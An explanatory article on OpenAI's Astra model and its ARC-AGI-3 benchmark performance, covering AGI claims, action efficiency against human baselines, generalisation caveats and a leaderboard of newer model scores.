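At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark designers attributed the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, and that many objected to an adapter rival developers couldn't use. Unequal access to the adapter matters for ranking companies. But the charge of prompt optimisation doesn't fit the description of the adapter very well, because keeping a model's reasoning is different from telling it how to play.

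ARC Prize takes a position between the two. It calls Astra a major advance and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games are less complex than the real world because their rules are deterministic and each has a fixed goal.

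Astra's efficiency is stronger evidence of learning than its total score. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understood it. The designers had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved.

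Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game it recorded the length of each moving part and the order in which to extend and retract them. In a separate experiment that let it write and run code, it built a maze solver, added rules for combat, and then modelled the movements of patrols. Astra would not have needed to work this gradually if it had a stored solution, so it was very probably working out the rules as it played. The human players had no code interpreter or notepad, so their results can't be compared with that experiment.

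The number of actions measures only experience within a game, not pretraining or practice on similar games, and a developer can write as many grid games as it likes. Astra's efficiency could come from a very general ability to learn, or from training on so many games that these ones resemble what it has already seen. Testing it on new games from the same series can't easily show which explanation is right, as was also true of the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on a narrow range of tasks.

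The cost figures for people also leave out the years a person spends growing up. People received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.6 cents per session as electricity.

The table gives some newer scores that ARC Prize's *Results* listed by 20 November 2026. The list doesn't distinguish between the two harnesses, so the scores in the last column may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

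| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
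| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Three companies now have models that score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is not unique to OpenAI. But Inkling 2 Small is less than 10 points behind Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-2 and about 95 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet designed the puzzles to measure how well a system learns new tasks from a few examples, yet a score of around 80% on them barely predicts whether a model can learn a simple game. The games may need abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and remembering over many turns. Developers may also have trained some models heavily on similar puzzles, and differences between harnesses could explain part of the gap.
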